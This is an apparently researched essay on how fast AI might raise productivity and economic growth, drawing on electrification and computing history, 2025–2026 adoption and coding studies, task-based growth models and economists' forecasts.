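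Engineers knew this in 1901, but most factories took another 20 years to change. One reason is that many machine tools couldn't yet take their own motors. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products. Electricity was also hard to buy. Factories generated most of their own until the 1910s, when large power companies spread and prices fell. David's main explanation is that owners had no reason to scrap a sound steam engine and the building designed around it, so electrification had to wait until they built new plants. One shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

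Records of individual factories support much of this account. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, studied manufacturers in North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Manufacturers that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. Factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or if a corporation owned them, which probably made it easier to raise money.

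Electricity can't explain the whole boom of the 1920s, though. Motors' share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If each factory that switched gained 25 per cent, the middle of Crocker's range, total output would have risen by only about 6 per cent. But total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76 per cent, according to figures in David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Either new factories designed around motors gained much more than 25 per cent or something else also raised productivity, and probably both. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better. Damron cites studies in which electrification accounts for between a quarter and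 a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

The delay was also shorter for countries that started later. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of that decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British manufacturers could copy designs that Americans had spent decades working out. Much of the 40-year lag was therefore spent finishing the invention, including the machine tools, the power grid and the factory layouts, rather than persuading people to use it.

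### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989. Economists called the contrast between the spread of computers and the slow growth of productivity the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox.

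One explanation was that businesses still owned too few computers for them to matter. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of national income and software about 0.7 per cent, while the stock of hardware grew by 17 per cent a year and that of software by 15 per cent. Their contribution to growth was therefore

(0.009 × 17) + (0.007 × 15) = 0.26 percentage points a year

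which is useful but easy to miss. David accepted the arithmetic but thought it left the collapse in productivity growth unexplained. He argued that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had by 1900, and that offices were using them much as early factories used motors. People produced better-looking letters and reports, but their employers seldom reorganised the work.

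American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, and Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, writes that David looked prescient. Output per hour had grown by 0.83 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996, and by early 2000 it was again growing by about 2 per cent. But the boom faded in the mid-2000s, and Krugman counts it as only a modest bump. The surge from computers was delayed, as it had been with electricity, but it was smaller. David and Wright had warned in 1999 that this could happen. They thought the history showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come.

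### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI and predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes four steps by which a technology changes the economy. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users try the product, and finally firms and institutions adapt to it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan matches each step to a measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with users for products, surveys for early use, and economic statistics for adaptation. A model that passes the bar exam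 has therefore done well only at the first step, because practicing law is different from answering exam questions.

Every step also has limits on its speed. Products have to be reliable as well as capable, users need time to learn them, and firms need time to reorganise. Laws and social norms may have to change. Narayanan thinks AI has largely finished learning from the internet and must now learn from being used. If so, slow adoption would also make products improve more slowly.

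In high-stakes work, safety sets a limit of its own, because a system that is right on average can still make a rare mistake that kills someone. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering m million miles without a death would be

e^(−m/100)

which falls to 5 per cent at about 300 million miles. A developer who wanted to be 95 per cent confident that its cars killed no more people than human drivers do would need about 300 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years to cover that distance. Six thousand cars would take one year, but a regulator would have to let them onto the road before anyone knew they were safe.

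In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that AI can't remove many of these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI. They describe their central claim as very weak, and in that form it is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how long the process will take. Their estimate of decades relies on precedents such as electrification, in which people had to do all the work of integrating the new technology.

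Some causes of delay would therefore shrink if AI reached human level, while others would not.

| Cause of delay | Example from electrification | With human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product is unfinished or unreliable | Machine tools had no place for a motor | Mostly disappears for cognitive work |
| Users have to learn how to use it | Few engineers could lay out an electric factory | Shrinks, because AI could do much of the learning |
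| Firms have to reorganise | Owners rearranged machines to suit the flow of work | Shrinks, but people still have to agree to the changes |
| Old equipment still works | Owners kept sound steam engines | Remains for physical production |
| Safety takes time to prove | Sparks from early motors could set fire to cotton lint | Remains where results are rare or slow |
| Laws have to change | Power companies needed to operate across town boundaries | Remains |

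### An employee instead of a motor

The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that human-level AI could help firms adapt to it, unlike the technologies in the second and third rows of the table. A motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, and a personal computer couldn't work out which reports its owner should stop writing. Human-level AI could do both. It could join a firm much as a new employee does, by reading the manuals, using the same software and asking colleagues when it was stuck. Firms regularly hire people without rebuilding anything, and most new employees are useful within months. If AI can join firms this way, the 40 years that factories needed to electrify are a poor guide to how long AI will take to change the economy.

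Competition could shorten the delay further. Electrification had to wait for new factories, which cost a lot and took years to build. A new firm that sells legal advice or software takes much less money and time to set up, so it could organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that hadn't changed.

This answer works only for AI that matches people, including at judgement and at learning on the job. Today's systems don't, so people still have to check their work and decide what they should do. Firms can also absorb new employees easily partly because they know roughly what people can do and whom to blame when something goes wrong. A firm that hired a thousand people in a week would struggle, however able they were. Even the best new employee at a drug company has to wait for trial results.

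The harder cognition is to reproduce, the more we can learn about AI from past delays. If developers reach human-level AI soon, the factors in the first three rows of the table will matter much less, and the delay will depend mostly on the other three. Those should matter a great deal to a hospital or a power station but very little to a firm that writes advertisements.

### Many users, few hours

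Generative AI has found users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, report that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and that the share kept rising until at least May 2026. The personal computer took about 16 years from IBM's first model to reach a similar share of American homes. (Homes and adults aren't the same measure, but the difference is too large for that to explain.)

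AI's effect on output depends on how much of their work people do with it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43 per cent of American workers used AI at work in early 2026, but for only 5.2 per cent of all working hours, according to TechInformed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, among people who use AI at work, 24 per cent had used it every day in the previous week and 30 per cent hadn't used it at all.

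FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which draws on the same kind of survey, estimates that AI saved 2.2 per cent of all working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier. If workers had turned all the extra time into output, AI would have added about half a percentage point to the year's growth in output per hour, about twice Sichel's estimate for computers. But workers are guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and some probably spend the saved time on longer breaks or on work that nobody needs.

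Firms seem to be adopting AI more slowly than their staff. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of workers said they used it. Part of the gap arises because a survey of firms counts a small shop and a huge bank once each. The rest suggests that many people use AI in jobs their employers haven't changed, roughly as factory owners attached electric motors to their old drive shafts.

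### Driverless cars

Narayanan cites driverless cars as an example of slow progress from a working method to a product in use. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June of that year, and by the company's own analysis they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total was less than 0.01 per cent of one year's driving.

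Waymo still faces restrictions despite its good average results. On 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, but it stopped its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix.

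Waymo's history only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. California's ban was a response to a failure of cognition, because Waymo's cars misjudged a closed road and a row of police cars that a capable human driver would have understood. Most of the years since 2009 probably went to similar failures, as developers kept finding unusual situations that their cars couldn't handle. The case therefore shows that driving was harder to reproduce than early demonstrations suggested, and it is weaker evidence that a machine as good as a person at everything would spread slowly. Some of the delay would have happened even with such a machine, because someone would still have had to build millions of cars and get permission to run them in each state.

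### Code written and software released

Programming should be the easiest place for AI to raise output quickly. Programmers adopt new tools early, no factory has to change, and a computer can test much of the work. Even so, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), a study of open-source projects, estimates that AI was writing 29 per cent of the Python functions contributed by Americans, yet the amount of code people contributed had risen by only 3.6 per cent.

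Newer tools have done much more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of proposed code changes each developer completed, and they reached the target in April 2026. Developers proposed about 12 per cent more changes when they first used AI, and the number grew as they used it more. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

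Some of the doubling may have had other causes. When He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was a gain of 46 per cent. The company also placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so other companies will probably gain less.

Two of their findings resemble what happened with the electric factory. First, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the only reason. Second, the extra code created a queue for review. The number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The company handed much of the checking to AI, and the share of changes that a person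 reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Developers had to undo no more changes than before, which is reassuring but doesn't show how much the new code was worth.

The gains shrink further before software reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through three generations of AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and releases by 30 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to steps that people still do, such as checking the code and deciding what to release.

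Each release may contain more than it used to, in which case 30 per cent is too low. But four large app stores had moderately more new apps and no rise in total use. A human-level AI could take over the reviewing and the decisions about what to build, which would probably close most of the gap between code and releases, but customers would have no more time to use the apps.

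## Economic growth when some tasks stay hard to automate

AI has sped up writing code much more than releasing software, because people still do some of the steps in between. The same may happen across the whole economy if AI takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people. How much growth follows depends partly on how many tasks AI takes over, how much cheaper it makes them, and how much production depends on the remaining tasks. Economists disagree about this, and their forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra annual growth to total annual growth above 30 per cent.

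### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, bases it on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. For small changes, it gives

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

with each task weighted by its share of the economy. Acemoglu took the inputs from other researchers' studies, which Erdil lists. Estimates by Eloundou and colleagues imply that language models could affect about 20 per cent of American tasks, weighted by wages. A study of computer vision found that only 23 per cent of the tasks such systems could do would be worth automating, and Acemoglu applied that share to AI in general. This leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent of tasks. AI saves a little under 30 per cent of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is about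 half their total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4 per cent. The gain over ten years is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu suspected that even this was too high. The early trials of AI tools covered tasks that are easy to learn, while much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success. Allowing for that brought his estimate down to 0.53 per cent.

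The formula doesn't force the answer to be small. In the table, the first row has Acemoglu's inputs and the others are illustrations.

| Assumption | Tasks AI could affect | Share worth automating | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Every affected task is worth automating | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI can also do many new tasks | 50% | 80% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
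| AI also does them much more cheaply | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% |

The last row is 24 times the first and comes to about 1.5 per cent a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

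The share of tasks worth automating is probably the most outdated input, because a task that was too expensive to automate a few years ago may be cheap to automate now. Mert Demirer and two colleagues found that the price of intelligence from language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to an abstract reprinted in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026).

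Erdil objects more broadly that a list of tasks exposed to 2023 models leaves out everything AI learns to do later. He does think the calculation is reasonable for what he calls "LLMs, but better".

Acemoglu's defence is that new abilities take a long time to become useful. In Fortune (2024) he argued that doctors could benefit from AI, but only from much more reliable models than the "gimmicks" that write Shakespearean sonnets. Earlier, in the Kent Clark Center's expert poll *AI and Growth*, he said that even much better AI would take time to perfect and then to adopt in complex organisations.

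That is a good argument for slow adoption, but the 20 per cent in Acemoglu's calculation measures what AI can do, and it is now badly out of date. His forecast of the total gain in TFP may be out of date too. Workers' own estimates imply that AI saved 2.2 per cent of working hours in early 2026. If labour earns 65 per cent of income and workers turned all the saved time into output, TFP would have risen by 1.4 per cent, twice what he expected over ten years. For the gain to still be within his forecast, more than half of the reported time saving must have been wasted or never have happened, which is possible.

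### From Baumol to weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol studied why live performances kept getting more expensive. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's time, but their pay has to keep up with wages in trades where productivity has risen, or fewer people will become musicians. Spending therefore shifts towards the work that is hardest to make more productive, and the economy's growth slows as that work becomes a larger part of it. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

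Michael Kremer proposed a related idea in 1993, named after the rubber O-rings that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Their failure destroyed the shuttle, however good its other parts were. Economists now call a task a "weak link" if production can't do without it and other tasks are poor substitutes for it.

Charles Jones's favourite example of how hard-to-automate tasks limit growth is computing. Conversable Economist quotes him as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electrification, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, but none of them raised the growth rate for long.

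Jones and Tonetti also looked at the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. That share rose to about 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though businesses now use vastly more computing power. If computers could easily replace other inputs, the share should have grown as computers got cheaper.

### The hardest tasks decide the outcome

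Hulten's theorem is unreliable for large changes, because it ignores how the tasks that improve depend on the tasks that don't. A simple way to include this is to treat total output as a harmonic mean of what the economy produces in each task:

output = 1 / (s/a + (1 − s)/b)

Here s is the share of today's economy made up of tasks that AI takes over. The amount of those tasks that gets done, compared with today, is a, and b is the same for the remaining tasks. Today a and b are both 1, so output is 1. If AI makes its tasks free, a grows without limit and s/a disappears. If the other tasks don't improve, b stays at 1, and output rises by a factor of

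1 / (1 − s)

| Share of tasks that become free | Output compared with today | Extra growth a year, spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 75% | 4 times | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12.2% |
| 99% | 100 times | 25.9% |

The 2 per cent row roughly represents the software industry. Even if AI made all software free, the economy would gain only about 2 per cent.

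Output doubles each time the share of tasks still to be automated halves. Automating 99 per cent of tasks instead of 98 therefore adds as much growth as automating the first half. Getting better at tasks AI already does adds very little. If half of all tasks became ten times as productive, output would rise 1.82-fold. If they became a million times as productive, it would still only double.

The formula can also be used to work out how many tasks AI would have to make free to reach a given growth rate. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. For it to grow by 10 per cent a year for 20 years, AI would have to make 78 per cent of tasks free by the end of that period. For 30 per cent a year, the share would have to be more than 99 per cent. A forecaster who expects 30 per cent a year for that long is therefore claiming that AI will make nearly every task in the economy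 free, including the ones that look hardest to automate now.

Most definitions of human-level AI cover only cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this case by assuming that cognitive work earns half of labour income, or a third of GDP. If AI made all of that work free, output would rise by 50 per cent. Over 20 years, this would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth, bringing it to about 4 per cent. Growth could be much higher if AI also improved the other two-thirds of the economy, for example by designing good robots.

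### How easily one task can replace another

The harmonic mean is only one possible assumption. Economists measure how easily tasks replace one another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, people use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. For σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti's general formula is

output compared with today = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

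and the harmonic mean is the case where σ is 0.5.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers. Those studies mostly give figures between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks should be lower. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and workers. All these figures come from ordinary changes in prices and wages. Nobody has measured σ when a third of the economy becomes free, so the right-hand columns can't be ruled out.

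The table also holds b at 1. In practice, people and equipment no longer needed for automated tasks would move to the others. If AI took over 90 per cent of tasks and everyone moved to the remaining 10 per cent, each of those would get ten times as many resources. With σ at 0.5, output would rise 100-fold instead of tenfold, which is the figure Erdil and Besiroglu give. Even with σ at 0.3, it would rise 27-fold. The static examples are therefore probably too pessimistic over several decades. They may be about right over a few years, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician.

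Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for such movement and lets automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. When they base it on the record of automation across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people have to keep doing some tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5 per cent a year in the model.

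The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate. The slow version has a less obvious problem: Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in yearly improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. A forecast for 2075 that depends on that estimate is best treated as an illustration.

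### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Their main argument starts from the fact that a richer economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers to run them. If AI can do everything workers do, building more chips adds workers. Doubling both machines and AI workers would double output with the same technology, and would also double research effort. Existing estimates of how much harder new ideas are becoming to find imply that the extra research would eventually raise productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25, so output would rise about 2.5-fold in total. People could reinvest the extra output, so each doubling would take less time than the one before.

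A second argument doesn't need any improvement in technology, and it connects the brain's computing power directly to growth. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the chip prices of 2023, enough computing to match one brain cost about $15,000. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

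For an economy that invests 20 per cent of its output, the limit is also about $15,000. If matching a worker takes ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. But they expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut it tenfold in a little over eight years. On this argument, a tenfold error about how hard thought is to reproduce would delay explosive growth by about eight years rather than prevent it.

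The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that a large increase in demand wouldn't raise chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, so the chip industry would have to grow enormously before AI could replace most labour.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these pieces in one simulation. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and lets more copies of it work on each one. This raises output, and the economy reinvests some of the extra output in AI. The model also includes factors that slow growth, such as the cost of expanding factories quickly and the fixed supply of resources like land.

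*GATE* is useful for seeing how the assumptions interact, but not for determining how hard the last tasks are to automate, because the user has to enter the effective compute needed for full automation. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and the difference between physical and cognitive tasks, two of the main reasons to expect some tasks to resist automation for a long time.

### Physical work, regulation and scarce inputs

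Erdil and Besiroglu consider the difficulty of automating physical work one of the better objections to their view. If general-purpose robots take decades longer than AI office workers, growth will be spread over a longer period. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12 per cent a year. They reply that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, so growth would speed up towards the end, and that 30 to 40 years looks like the longest plausible delay. They base that limit on their estimate that full automation would take at most about ten orders of magnitude more training computation than AI's first noticeable effect on the economy.

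This reply is weaker for robots than for office work, because robots also need data from the physical world and each additional robot needs its own body.

On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers between the 1780s and 1840s, but failed to keep its industrial technology to itself. They think AI would be just as hard to hold back because it is so valuable to its users. But England was trying to stop other countries from using machines they wanted. A rule that a doctor must sign every diagnosis applies to a country's own hospitals and is much easier to enforce. If enough professions keep such rules, they could become weak links even after AI is good enough to do the work.

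Land and energy look less likely to limit growth, at least at first. Only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land is built up, and the sunlight reaching Earth supplies roughly 1,000 times the energy people use. Output could grow perhaps a hundredfold before land ran short, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30 per cent a year that would take about 17 years, long enough for the growth to count as explosive. Physical capital may be a tighter limit. China sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year, with single years near 15 per cent, and explosive growth needs twice the rate of those best years.

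In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. By their account, Dario Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 per cent a year. With the harmonic mean, output doubles in a year only if AI makes half of the remaining tasks free in that year. Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

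### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in most official forecasts.

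They also asked respondents to assume rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. Economists gave this a 14 per cent chance. In that case, the median economist expected growth of 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050, while AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The economists were very unsure about 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

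These are surprisingly low numbers for a world with AI that capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that the rapid scenario would make the economy of 2050 only 25 per cent larger than economists otherwise expect. With the harmonic mean, that is what would happen if AI made just one-fifth more of the economy free. With σ at 0.3, it would be about two-fifths. The economists must therefore expect slow adoption or very weak links. (They also expect many people to stop working, which would reduce output.)

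Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about growth more because of differing views on the economic effects of very capable AI than because of differing views on how soon it will arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes much of the dispute to weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that limit overall output. So even if everyone agreed on a date for human-level AI, their growth forecasts would probably still differ widely.

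Later surveys don't show a rapid shift towards the high forecasts. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of the 94 economists surveyed by the Financial Times in October 2026 expected AI to bring significant growth to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point or five. In the same month, *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that about 80 per cent of each group in a newer Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much as it did in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by then under "singularity-like conditions". The median economist in the institute's earlier survey expected about that level in 2050, though Clark's figure may include inflation.

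EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20 per cent chance. One bet is weak evidence of wider opinion, but 20 per cent is high for an outcome that most economists in the surveys seem to consider almost impossible.

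### Productivity and jobs in 2026

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. An annual rate shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a year, and the actual rise during the quarter was about 1.2 per cent. An error of half a percentage point in the quarterly figure would move the annual rate by two points.

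In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked at a longer period. They conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it captures little of the newest agents' effect. GDP is an even less direct measure of AI's effect than productivity, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive.

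Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. They can't easily see what would have happened without AI, so their answers about the past may miss small effects. Their forecasts may simply reflect what they have been reading.

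None of this is strong evidence against an eventual explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future in which AI automates everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which people always keep some tasks. The data are stronger evidence against the claim that an explosion has already started.

The evidence on jobs is unclear as well. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labour market have been small and somewhat mixed so far. Karger and colleagues cite 2026 research that found employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, although wages there had not fallen. The lag began around the time of ChatGPT's release, too early for AI to have replaced many people, so at least part of it probably has another cause.

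Studies that compare occupations come closer to isolating AI's effect, but they disagree too. Karger and colleagues describe one that found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers, but the fall was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that employers hire fewer young workers because they have adopted AI, though employers might also stop hiring because they expect to use AI later.

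Even if AI caused all of the American fall, the effect on growth would be modest. If young workers in exposed jobs made up, say, 3 per cent of all employees, a 13 per cent fall would remove about 0.4 per cent of jobs. If AI did all of the missing work, output per worker would rise by about 0.4 per cent over several years. This rise would be very hard to see in the productivity statistics, although graduates looking for a first job would quite easily notice the loss of jobs.
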